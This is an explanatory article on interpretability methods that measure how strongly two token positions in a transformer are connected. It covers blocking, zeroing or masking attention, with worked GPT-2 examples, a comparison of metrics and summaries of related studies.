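# Measuring how strongly two token positions in a transformer are connected by intervening on attention

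## How information moves between token positions and what a connectedness score is

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It breaks a text into pieces called tokens, updates a list of numbers for each token in a series of steps, and then assigns a probability to each possible next token. Most of the updating happens separately at each token's position, but one operation, attention, makes the numbers at one position depend on the numbers at another.

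We can test how strongly two token positions are connected by blocking attention between them, running the model again, and seeing how much its answer changes. The size of that change is a connectedness score, which measures how much a particular task depends on information passing directly from one position to the other.

A standard sentence for trying this out is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Most readers would continue it with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers call the task indirect-object identification, because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". It looks trivial, but the model has to bring the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence and also rank it above "John", which is just as much a name and occurs twice as often. Four places in the sentence have names of their own:

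| Name | Word | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| IO | Mary | 2 | the indirect object, and the right answer |
| S1 | John | 4 | first mention of the subject |
| S2 | John | 10 | second mention of the subject |
| END | to | 14 | the last word, where the model makes its prediction |

### Tokens, positions and layers

GPT-2 splits the example into 14 pieces called tokens, one for each of its thirteen words and one for the comma. Longer or rarer words take several tokens each. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the athlete Pietro Mennea, whose name is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". A position is a place in the sequence. The token "John" appears at two positions, and a connection to one of them can have quite a different effect from a connection to the other.

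The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. It also adds a vector that depends on the position, so the two occurrences of "John" start out slightly different. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 12 in this model. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the addition from attention, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the addition from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Because each layer only adds to the vector, researchers call the running total the residual stream. The MLP takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back at the same position.

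After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at END into a raw score, called a logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. One complete run, from the input tokens to the predicted next token, is called a forward pass. The prediction is computed from the vector at END alone, so any information about "Mary" that affects the prediction must have reached position 14 by the end of the last layer.

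### How one position reads another

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, using three matrices that it learned in training. The query and key determine how much one position reads from another, and the value is the content that it reads. Call the position that reads the destination, $i$, and the position whose information it reads the source, $j$. The head takes the dot product of the destination's query with the source's key, a number that grows as the two vectors line up, and divides it by the square root of their length $d$. Softmax then turns the results into attention weights:

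$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and a fourth matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to the size of the residual stream:

$$\text{head output at } i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

The layer's attention addition $a_i$ is the sum of these outputs over all heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives the more compact form common in the literature, which handles all positions at once: $\text{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$.

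A destination's weights in one head always sum to one. If a destination could read three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sums above stop at $i$ because of the causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero. END can therefore read "Mary", but "Mary" can never read END. (BERT, an older Google model that figures in some of this research, has no such mask, and each of its positions can read all the others.)

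The model learns which queries and keys line up, and the match can depend on quite specific properties. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They broke the vectors down into features, which are directions that represent recognizable properties. In the heads that carried the name forward, part of the match came from a feature at "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When they scaled down that feature in the keys of those heads, the model produced generic aunt names instead.

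An attention edge carries information from one source position to one destination position through one head in one layer. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so 144 edges join "Mary" to END. The sentence's 14 positions form 91 pairs of an earlier and a later position, which makes 13,104 edges, not counting edges from a position to itself. A connectedness score normally treats all the edges between two positions, or all those within a range of layers, as a single connection. Geva and colleagues reverse the terms used here, calling the position that receives information the "source" and the position it comes from the "target".

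Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. The initial lookup of vectors, the MLPs, the normalization steps and the final matrix each work on one position at a time. Geva and colleagues base their method on this fact, since anything a prediction needs from elsewhere in the text has to arrive through attention. If an experimenter blocks every edge from one group of positions to another, in every head and layer, no information can pass directly from the first group to the second.

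Even if END cannot read "Mary" in any layer, information from "Mary" can still reach it indirectly. The next word, "and", can read "Mary" in layer 1, and END can read "and" in layer 2 or later. A position that passes information on this way is a relay position, and any of the eleven positions between "Mary" and END could be one. Relays are ruled out only by a clean split of the text, where no position after the split can read anything before it. For example, if none of the five words after the comma could read the comma or anything before it, the model would process "John gave a book to" with no information from "Mary".

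An edge can carry more than the word at its source. In layer 1, it carries only the token and its position. By layer 8, the vector at the second "John" may well include the fact that the name appeared earlier, because attention in the previous seven layers could have moved that information from the first "John". The experiment therefore measures connections between positions, with whatever information has accumulated there, rather than connections between words.

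### Defining the score

Let $m$ be some number that summarizes how well the model does on the task, and let $S$ and $D$ be the source and destination positions. The connectedness score is the outcome before the intervention minus the outcome after it:

$$C(S \to D) = m_{\text{before}} - m_{\text{after}}$$

For the example, the usual outcome is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", both at END. The softmax denominators cancel when one probability is divided by the other, so the exponential of the logit difference is simply how many times likelier "Mary" is than "John". Suppose the difference is 3 in an ordinary forward pass, which makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely. With the edges from "Mary" to END blocked, suppose it falls to 1, or about 2.7 times as likely. The score of that connection is 2. (These numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

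A positive score means the connection helped the right answer, because removing it made the outcome worse. The score is negative when the connection worked against the right answer. For example, a head that copies "John" to the end of the sentence raises the logit of "John", which is the wrong answer, so the model does better at this task without it. Some papers report the change as after minus before, which reverses the sign. Geva and colleagues plot the relative change in the probability of the right answer, so a helpful connection appears as a drop in their graphs.

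A score near zero is harder to interpret because it doesn't distinguish between several possibilities. The connection may carry nothing relevant, a relay may deliver the same information by another route, or the connection may carry both helpful and harmful information whose effects roughly cancel.

A connection can have a high score even if the answer itself did not travel along it. For example, the second "John" position need not hold the name "Mary", but its connection to END could still matter a great deal. What END reads there becomes part of END's vector, which determines END's queries in later layers. Information about the repeated name can therefore reduce how much END reads from either "John" and leave more weight for "Mary". If the connection is blocked, END may read the wrong name in a later layer through edges that were not blocked.

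The score also depends on the model, the wording of the sentence, the outcome being measured and how the edges are blocked, so "Mary" and "to" have no single connectedness score that applies across all setups.

### Why attention weights do not give the score

Reading off the attention weights would take far less compute. A single forward pass produces all of them, while scoring the 91 pairs in the example takes 91 further passes. The weights also seem to provide the desired measurement, a table of how much each position reads from each other position.

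The formula shows why attention weights fall short as a measure of connectedness. Each weight multiplies a value vector, so even a weight of 0.9 moves almost no information if that vector is close to zero or if $W_O$ maps it close to zero. The weights must also sum to one, so a head still assigns weight to some positions when none of them holds information useful to it. Even when a head moves a large vector to the destination, later layers may not use it for the task, so the weight alone doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on that vector.

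Experiments support the same conclusion. Kadem and Zheng review the debate, which began in earnest in 2019. Jain and Wallace found that they could swap a model's attention weights for very different ones and get the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found only a weak correlation between a token's attention weight and gradient-based measures of its importance, and removing the tokens with the highest weights often changed little. Most of the models in those two studies were text classifiers of older designs with an attention layer on top, so the results may not hold for a GPT-style model with 144 heads. The argument from the formula still applies to such a model, and it is stronger when there are many layers of attention, because by the middle of the network a position's vector is already a mixture of many tokens.

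Wiegreffe and Pinter, also in 2019, drew a distinction that is still used between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it reflects what the model computes. An attention map in which END puts a heavy weight on "Mary" is very plausible. Testing whether it is faithful requires an intervention, which means removing the connection that supposedly matters and checking whether the output changes. Attention weights are still a reasonable way to decide which connections to test first.

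### Where the measurement comes from

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) removed attention in BERT to help find the layers in which a verb's position picks up whether its subject is singular or plural. Geva and colleagues (2023) named the technique of blocking attention to locate information flow "attention knockout", after the practice in genetics of disabling a gene to learn what it does. They used it to follow facts, such as who owns Beats Music, from the subject of a sentence to the model's prediction.

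In August 2023, Felix Hofstätter and a fellow student who posts as cozyfractal introduced the term "connectedness" in a LessWrong post about their final project for ARENA, a training program for AI safety engineers. They used it to mean how important the information that moves between two tokens, or two groups of tokens, is to a specific task. They wanted a tool that would draw these connections as arrows over a long prompt, such as a page of code, and show whether a model collects the information in a function definition at one position or reads the definition's tokens one by one at the end. They hoped that such maps might eventually help detect planning or deception, which may require moving information over long distances in a text. They built the working version in a week and acknowledged that it lacked formal rigor. The term has not become standard, but connectedness is measured by the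 change in output after an intervention on attention, the same kind of measurement that Geva and colleagues had made a few months earlier.

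## Choosing the positions and the outcome to measure

The score of 2 for "Mary" and END depended on choices made before any intervention: one source token, one destination token, one sentence, and the logit difference between two names as the outcome.

### Positions and prompts

If the question is what the answer depends on, END is the obvious destination, since the model makes its prediction there. If a name fills several tokens, like "Pietro Mennea", the source needs to include all of them, because the model may recover the name from any token it can still read. A source can also be a whole region of the prompt. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a long puzzle prompt a model relied on, using the system instructions, the worked demonstrations and the description of the puzzle to solve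 as sources.

One sentence is weak evidence for a claim, so experimenters usually build many prompts from one template and average the scores. They then have to define positions by role rather than by number. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to", the right answer is still "Mary", but it is now at position 4 instead of position 2. Averaging the scores for "position 2 to END" over both name orders would mix connections from the right answer with connections from the wrong one.

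It also makes sense to use prompts that the model gets right, unless the experiment is about its errors. The findings then hold only for prompts of that kind. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make this point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* about a related method, activation patching, which overwrites some of a model's internal values with values from another forward pass. The point applies equally to blocking attention.

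### Five outcomes compared

Suppose for a moment that the model could only answer "Mary" or "John". The probability $p$ of "Mary" would then follow from the logit difference $\Delta$ alone:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

On an easy prompt where $p$ is 0.99, $\Delta$ is about 4.60. If blocking a connection lowers $\Delta$ by 1.65, $p$ falls to 0.95. On a hard prompt where $p$ is 0.50, $\Delta$ is 0, and the same fall in $\Delta$ lowers $p$ to 0.16. The two connections are equally strong when measured by logit difference, but the second is more than eight times as strong when measured by the change in probability.

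With two possible answers and a single prompt, switching between these two scales can't reorder the connections, because they are all measured from the same baseline. The order can change when connections are compared across prompts. For example, a connection that lowers $\Delta$ by 2 on the easy prompt lowers the probability by 6 percentage points, while one that lowers $\Delta$ by 1 on the hard prompt lowers the probability by 23.

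A real model spreads probability over some 50,000 tokens, so the measures can differ in another way. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.60, "John" has 0.03, and thousands of other tokens share the rest. An intervention then makes the model less likely to name anyone, and both probabilities halve. "Mary" is still 20 times as likely as "John", so the logit difference stays at about 3, even though the right answer has lost half its probability.

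KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the whole next-token distribution before the intervention, $P$, with the one after it, $Q$. The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The table shows all five outcomes for the three invented cases. In the last case, the other tokens gain probability in proportion to what they had before.

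| Outcome | Easy prompt: 0.99 to 0.95 | Hard prompt: 0.50 to 0.16 | Both names halved: 0.60 to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0 |
| Fall in probability | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Fall in log-probability | 0.04 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | stays right | a tie becomes wrong | stays right |
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

A logit difference measures only how strongly the model prefers one chosen token over another. This suits the example because a connection that only makes the model expect some name doesn't help it choose between the two names. KL divergence measures any change in the model's next-token distribution, including an irrelevant shift in probability from "the" to "a". It is useful when no single next token is right, as in experiments on whole sentences.

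Log-probability measures relative change, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.25 counts the same as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. It hardly changes while the model is nearly certain of the answer. Accuracy is the crudest of the five measures. If three connections each add 1 to a logit difference of 3, cutting any one of them leaves a difference of 2, so the model still answers correctly and all three connections score zero.

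Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several outcomes, which takes little compute compared with the forward passes, and they trust the logit difference most when the outcomes disagree. They prefer it because heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream, so their effects on the logits are also additive if we ignore a normalization step. A head that always lowers the "John" logit by 1 has the same effect on the logit difference on every prompt, but its effect on the probability depends on what the rest of the model contributes to the logits.

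That is a good argument if the aim is to find out what the parts of a model contribute, but someone who wants to know how often the model will output "Mary" has reason to prefer the probability.

The logit difference can fall either because the logit for "Mary" fell or because the logit for "John" rose, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also looking at the two answers separately. An intervention that breaks the model will also tend to push the difference toward zero. This looks like the loss of a helpful connection on prompts the model gets right, and like the removal of a harmful one on prompts it gets wrong.

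KL divergence is also prone to rounding error. Most connections barely affect the output, so the two distributions being compared are nearly identical. The standard code then adds up terms that are much larger than the divergence and almost cancel, so rounding errors can be large relative to the result. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested this by cutting connections between the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 models one at a time. PyTorch is the software most researchers use for such work. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 19% of the scores for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small were negative or off by more than 10%, compared with 59% in GPT-2 medium.

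The errors were in scores below about one millionth, and the 1,000 strongest connections stayed the same. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, only 38% of the supposed top 1,000 in GPT-2 medium belonged there. Computing the divergence from the logits rather than from rounded probabilities removed nearly all of the errors. A negative KL score is therefore an arithmetic error, not a sign of a harmful connection. Rounding can also turn a small probability into exactly zero, which makes the divergence infinite. This happened with the small open model Pythia-160M in the experiments for *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026).

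### Dividing by a baseline

A fall of 2 means more when the logit difference was 3 than when it was 10, so researchers often divide by the starting value. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the fractional logit difference decrease, the share of the original difference that an intervention removes. For "Mary" and END, that would be two thirds. The ratio is unreliable when the starting value is small. A prompt whose difference drops from 0.1 to −0.4 scores 500%, and a few such prompts can dominate an average. Dividing the average fall by the average starting value avoids most of this problem.

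Nishat and colleagues needed a different formula. Their models solved ARC puzzles, in which a few pairs of colored grids show a rule and the model has to apply it to a new grid. The answer is a whole grid of many tokens, with no single wrong token to set against it. They fed the model the right answer token by token and took the mean log-probability per token, $\bar{\ell}_0$ in the ordinary forward pass and $\bar{\ell}_m$ with a region of the prompt masked:

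$$\Delta_{\%} = \frac{\bar{\ell}_m - \bar{\ell}_0}{|\bar{\ell}_0|} \times 100$$

The change is after minus before, so a negative value means that the region supported the answer. Nishat and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes across models, because the same absolute change gives a larger percentage for a model that was more confident at the start. For example, a fall of 0.04 in mean log-probability is about −400% for a model that gives each answer token a probability of 0.99, but about −6% for one that gives each token 0.50. The sign of an effect and the layer at which it appears are still comparable, and Nishat and colleagues compared those across their three models.

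### How the metric changed earlier conclusions

In 2023 there was little agreement on these choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) showed that they could determine what a study found. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", altered the subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored the original MLP outputs at one token position at a time. An influential 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues had proposed that models look up such facts at the last token of the subject.

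The effects at that last token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle tokens of the subject when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda altered the subject with random noise instead of swapping in another landmark, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the choice of metric even changed which position appeared to matter more.

Their other main finding is that probability can miss parts of the model that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that noticeably hurt its performance on indirect-object identification, and probability missed one of them. The altered prompts had already cut the probability of the right name to 0.03 on average, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, so a negative effect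 had to reach about −0.027. The missed head's effect was −0.022. With a stronger alteration that replaced all the names, the probability started at 0.0005 and neither head was detected, while the logit difference still detected both.

Zhang and Nanda restored components, whereas a connectedness experiment blocks attention in an otherwise ordinary forward pass. The problem is then the upper limit on probability rather than the lower one. If "Mary" starts with a probability of 0.99, blocking a harmful connection can raise it by at most 0.01, however strong the connection was.

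### Connections that harm the task

Harmful connections are normal. In their post *Understanding the information flow inside large language models*, Hofstätter and cozyfractal report one from the first "John" to END in the "Mary" sentence. They suspect it comes from a head that copies the wrong name. KL divergence would have given this connection a positive score like any other.

*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on harm, examining why models that read both images and text give worse answers when irrelevant images accompany the relevant one. The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 28 layers, and multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. An answer counted as right only if the model chose it under every rotation of the options. A model guessing among four options would pass only once in 256 tries, so an intervention that broadly damaged the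 model would rarely look like a repair.

In an experiment by Huynh and colleagues, five irrelevant images, or distractors, turned 2,323 right answers into wrong ones, while another 4,118 answers stayed right. The researchers then blocked attention in layers 9 to 17 and counted how many answers changed in each group.

| What they blocked | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
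| Distractors to the last position | 3% [3, 4] | 2% [1, 2] |
| Distractors to all text after the images | 47% [45, 49] | 5% [4, 6] |
| Distractors to everything else | 56% [54, 58] | 5% [4, 5] |
| Everything earlier to every image | 10% [9, 12] | 57% [55, 58] |

The intervals come from a bootstrap. For the repairs, this means drawing 2,323 questions at random from the original 2,323, with repeats allowed, recomputing the percentage, and doing this 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. It reflects chance variation in which questions were in the set, but not uncertainty about other models or other kinds of distractor.

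The first two rows differ only in the destination. If Huynh and colleagues had looked only at the last position, which seemed the obvious choice, they would have concluded that the distractors barely mattered. Most of the harm came through the other text, chiefly the question, which took in information from the distractors before the last position attended to it. The first row is also a useful control, because distractors had changed the answers in this set from right to wrong. One might therefore expect any disturbance to change many of them back, but this one did not.

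The mask in the last row blocks attention between images. Its very poor results here are a slightly unfair test, because its inventors meant it for models trained with the mask in place. When Huynh and colleagues trained a model that way, it did better than the original.

### What averages hide

Blocking the path from distractors to text corrected about 1,090 answers and broke about 200. Overall accuracy would show only the net gain of about 890, hiding the fact that the connection also helped with some answers. If the two groups had been equal in size, overall accuracy would not have changed.

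A head that copies whichever name comes first to END would have opposite effects on the logit difference in the original and swapped sentences. Suppose blocking the connection from position 2 to END lowers the logit difference by 1.5 when "Mary" comes first and raises it by 1.5 when "John" does. Over an even mix of prompts, the connection scores zero, although it affected every prompt. More prompts would only narrow the interval around zero. Defining the source by role keeps the effects from cancelling. Blocking "Mary" to END then lowers the logit difference by 0.75 on average, and blocking the first "John" to END raises it by 0.75.

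Researchers who search for circuits, small sets of components and connections that can do a task by themselves, have met the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a circuit matched the full model well on average but failed on individual inputs. It also cites a 2026 study of indirect-object identification by Franco and colleagues, in which circuits traced separately for each prompt fell into families. An average over these families may not describe any of them.

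Effects in different layers can cancel in the same way. In one of the puzzle models that Nishat and colleagues examined, the worked demonstrations competed with the right answer in the early layers and supported it from about layer 13 on. They tested this on a selected prompt, so it may not be typical, but a single score for all layers would have merged the two effects. The forward passes already produce a score for every prompt, so it takes little extra work to plot those scores, or at least count how many are positive and how many negative. This shows whether an average near zero comes from a connection with little effect or from one whose effect is positive on some prompts and negative on others.

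## Cutting the connection: zeroing, masking and weakening attention

After choosing the positions and an outcome, the experimenter stops END from attending to "Mary". Several methods do this, and they can give different results for the same edge, sometimes even on whether it helps or harms the answer.

### A knockout step by step

An attention knockout compares two forward passes on the same text. To measure the connection from "Mary" to END:

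1. Run the model normally and record the logit difference at END.
2. Choose the heads and layers in which to block the connection. Blocking it completely in GPT-2 small means choosing all 144 heads.
3. Run the model again on the same tokens. In each chosen head, change the entry in row 14, column 2 of the attention matrix, which governs how much END reads from "Mary".
4. Let the rest of the layer and all later layers compute from the altered result.
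5. Record the new logit difference and subtract it from the old one.

Cutting a connection leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but no method of cutting keeps the computation in later layers fixed. For example, a cut in layer 1 also changes END's queries in later layers, and may change all the information END receives through attention there.

Fast attention code never writes out the full matrix of attention weights, so experimenters often switch to slower code that does. Running the altered code once with nothing cut is also a useful check. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) did this in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* and got exactly the same loss as with the unaltered code.

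### What zeroing and masking do to a head's output

Zeroing sets the attention weight $A_{ij}$ to 0 after the softmax. Masking sets the score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions. This also makes $A_{ij}$ 0, but the softmax scales up the other weights so that they sum to one.

Take a single destination, so that the index $i$ can be dropped, and write $z = \sum_t A_t v_t$ for the head's weighted average of values. Zeroing removes one term from the sum:

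$$z_{\text{zero}} = z - A_j v_j$$

Masking removes the same term and divides what remains by the remaining weight:

$$z_{\text{mask}} = \frac{z - A_j v_j}{1 - A_j}$$

Subtracting the original $z$ gives the change that masking makes:

$$z_{\text{mask}} - z = -\frac{A_j\,(v_j - z)}{1 - A_j}$$

Zeroing thus subtracts the source's entire contribution, while masking removes only the difference between the source's value and the head's average. If $v_j$ equaled $z$, masking would change nothing, however large the weight.

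Suppose a head attends to three sources with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values 1, 5 and 2. (Real values are vectors, with 64 numbers each in GPT-2 small.) The clean output is 0.6 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 2.3. Zeroing the second source leaves 0.8, and masking it gives 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14. The table shows the same calculations for each source.

| Source cut | Weight | Value | Output after zeroing | Output after masking |
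|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1 | 1.70 | 4.25 |
| Second | 0.3 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 2.10 | 2.33 |

Zeroing and masking move the output in opposite directions for the first and third sources. If a larger output from this head raises the logit of "Mary", zeroing makes the first source look helpful and masking makes it look harmful. Both results are correct, because the first source adds 0.6 to the output but also takes up attention weight that would otherwise go to sources with larger values.

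Adding the same constant to every value also changes the zeroing scores. If 10 is added to all three values, the clean output rises to 12.3. Masking the second source still lowers the output by 1.16, but zeroing it now lowers the output by 4.5 instead of 1.5. This matters in GPT-2 because each head adds the same learned bias to all its value vectors. The attention weights sum to one, so an unmodified head always passes on exactly one copy of that bias. Some analysis software therefore moves the bias out of the values and adds it after $W_O$, which changes the zeroing scores but not the model's ordinary predictions.

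Mudarisov and colleagues give the general formulas for cutting several sources at once. Let $a$ be the total weight removed, $\mu_{\text{cut}}$ the weighted average of the removed values, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ the weighted average of the others:

$$z_{\text{zero}} - z = -a\,\mu_{\text{cut}} \qquad\qquad z_{\text{mask}} - z = -a\,(\mu_{\text{cut}} - \mu_{\text{rest}})$$

Masking changes the head's output less than zeroing does whenever $\mu_{\text{cut}}$ is closer to $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ than to zero. If the two averages are orthogonal and equally long, masking changes the output more, by a factor of about 1.4.

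The same structure appears in Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, who wanted to know which heads in models that read images matter for each word of a caption. Running a separate knockout for each head would be slow (one of their models has 1,024), so they estimated the effect of masking a set $R$ of image positions from gradients:

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_j}$$

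Here $\Delta$ is the fall in the word's logit, read off at the head's own layer. The term $G_j$ is how fast that logit rises with the weight on source $j$, and $\bar{G}$ is the weighted average of $G$ over all sources. Subtracting $\bar{G}$ accounts for the weight that moves to other sources. The corresponding estimate for zeroing would be $\sum_{j \in R} A_j G_j$.

### Weaker and wider cuts

Hofstätter and cozyfractal also tried multiplying a weight by a factor $\alpha$ after the softmax, which they call dampening:

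$$z_{\alpha} = z - (1 - \alpha)\,A_j v_j$$

Multiplying the attention weight by $\alpha$ zeroes it when $\alpha = 0$ and leaves it unchanged when $\alpha = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 2$ doubles the weight, which tests the effect of the destination reading more from the source. The head's output changes linearly with $\alpha$, but the model's answer may not, so trying a few values can show whether most of the effect comes from the first small reduction or only from the complete cut. Masking can also be made gradual by adding $\ln \alpha$ to the score before the softmax. This multiplies the source's exponential by $\alpha$, and the softmax then rescales all the weights so that they still sum to 1.

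*Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders* (2026) compares masking with swapping the weights of two sources after the softmax, which also keeps the weights summing to one. Swapping the weights of the second and third sources in the example gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and an output of 1.7. The first source's weight doesn't increase, as it does with masking. However, the second source still has a weight of 0.1, and the result depends on which source it is swapped with.

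Hofstätter and cozyfractal's "crop" hides a whole prefix. END can then read neither "Mary" nor anything before it. They did this by patching, using a forward pass on a prompt with its opening removed, but masking gives a simpler version:

$$z_{\text{crop}} = \frac{\sum_{t=j+1}^{i} A_t v_t}{\sum_{t=j+1}^{i} A_t}$$

A crop score measures the effect of hiding the whole prefix up to position $j$, not just position $j$. Cropping at the second "John" hides the first ten tokens from END, including the earlier mentions of both names. The difference between the scores for cropping at positions 9 and 10 measures the effect of the second "John" when END can't read any earlier token. Positions after the crop can still read the prefix and pass information from it to END, unless the experimenter crops their attention too.

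### Editing the source instead of the edge

An experimenter can also leave the attention weights unchanged and set the source's value vector to zero. For a single destination, this is identical to zeroing the weight, since $A_j \times 0$ equals $0 \times v_j$. But changing the stored value vector cuts the source's edges to every destination at once, including its edge to itself.

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, turned this edit into a measurement a few months before Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout. Their method, Value Zeroing, works on one layer at a time. It sets the value vectors of token $j$ to zero in every head of the layer, recomputes the layer, and compares its output at each position $i$ with the original:

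$$C_{ij}^{\ell} = 1 - \cos\left(x_i^{\ell},\; \tilde{x}_i^{\ell, \neg j}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i^{\ell, \neg j}$ is the output without the value of $j$, and the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. This gives a table for each layer showing how much each position depends on every other. Because the comparison uses the whole layer's output, it accounts for the MLP, the normalization and the vector the position already had, which attention weights leave out.

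Mohebbi and colleagues tested the scores on sentences in which grammar determines the important word, such as the subject that makes a verb singular or plural. They checked whether the scores picked out that word and whether the scores matched the results of probes, which are small classifiers trained to read grammatical information from a layer's vectors. They also tested how well the scores reflected the model's predictions. Value Zeroing did better than attention weights and the other methods they compared.

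In a later post, *value zeroing*, Mohebbi gives an example from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for the sentence "Either you win the game or you ___ the game". In layers 4 to 7, words drew on their counterparts in the other half of the sentence, with "you" drawing on the other "you" and "win" on the blank. Mohebbi also explains that the method leaves queries and keys unchanged because removing a token from the input changes the attention pattern being studied. For example, given "The movie is great. I really liked it.", one model attended mostly to "great". When researchers blanked out that word, the model stayed just as confident that the review was positive because its attention moved to "liked".

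Unlike a connectedness score, Value Zeroing measures how far a vector moved, not whether the movement mattered for a task. It needs no right answer, so it is easy to apply to any text, but it can't distinguish a helpful connection from a harmful one. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later applied it to both BERT and GPT-2, alongside a method that patches values.

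Setting a stored key to zero is riskier. When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and overwriting them with zeros looks like an easy way to erase a source. But a zero key produces a score of 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1:

$$z_{\text{erased}} = \frac{\sum_{t \ne j} e^{s_t}\, v_t}{1 + \sum_{t \ne j} e^{s_t}}$$

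Attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 could come from exponentiated scores of 6, 3 and 1 or of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An ordinary head gives the same output in both cases. Erasing the second source lowers its weight to 0.125 in the first case, and the output is 1.0. In the second case, erasing it raises its weight to 0.59, and the output is 0.47 because the erased source receives most of the head's attention but contributes nothing.

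Trained models have some small keys even without intervention, and these can matter. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found keys with nearly zero norm at positions that drew heavy attention in models that handle sound and video. Removing the strongest dimension of those keys shifted attention to other positions, and the models did worse on two benchmarks.

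### The case for each cut

Hofstätter and cozyfractal relied mainly on zeroing and consider masking less principled, because masking one source position increases the attention the destination pays to all the others in that head. If masking attention from END to "Mary" lowers the logit difference, the cause could be the missing "Mary" or the extra weight on "John". Zeroing avoids this problem within a head. Zeroing two sources together also changes the head's output by exactly the sum of the two separate changes.

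Masking can hide a connection too. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.4 to "Mary", 0.4 to a relay that carries the same vector, and 0.2 to a third position. If the values are 5, 5 and 0, the output is 4. Zeroing "Mary" halves the output to 2, while masking "Mary" lowers it only to 3.33, because much of the weight moves to the relay. This smaller effect is a fault if the question is whether the head was using "Mary", but not if the question is whether the answer could survive without that edge.

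Papers on attention knockout still usually use masking. Geva and colleagues did so a few months before the ARENA project, and Wahba and colleagues did so in 2026. There is a good reason for this choice. During training, a head's attention weights always sum to one, so its output is always a weighted average of value vectors, and later layers have adapted to such outputs. If zeroing removes a source with a weight of 0.9, the remaining weights sum to only 0.1. The head's output may then be abnormally small, which alone can cause the model to make errors. Masking leaves a proper average over fewer positions, and heads already attend over varying numbers of positions in every text because of the causal mask.

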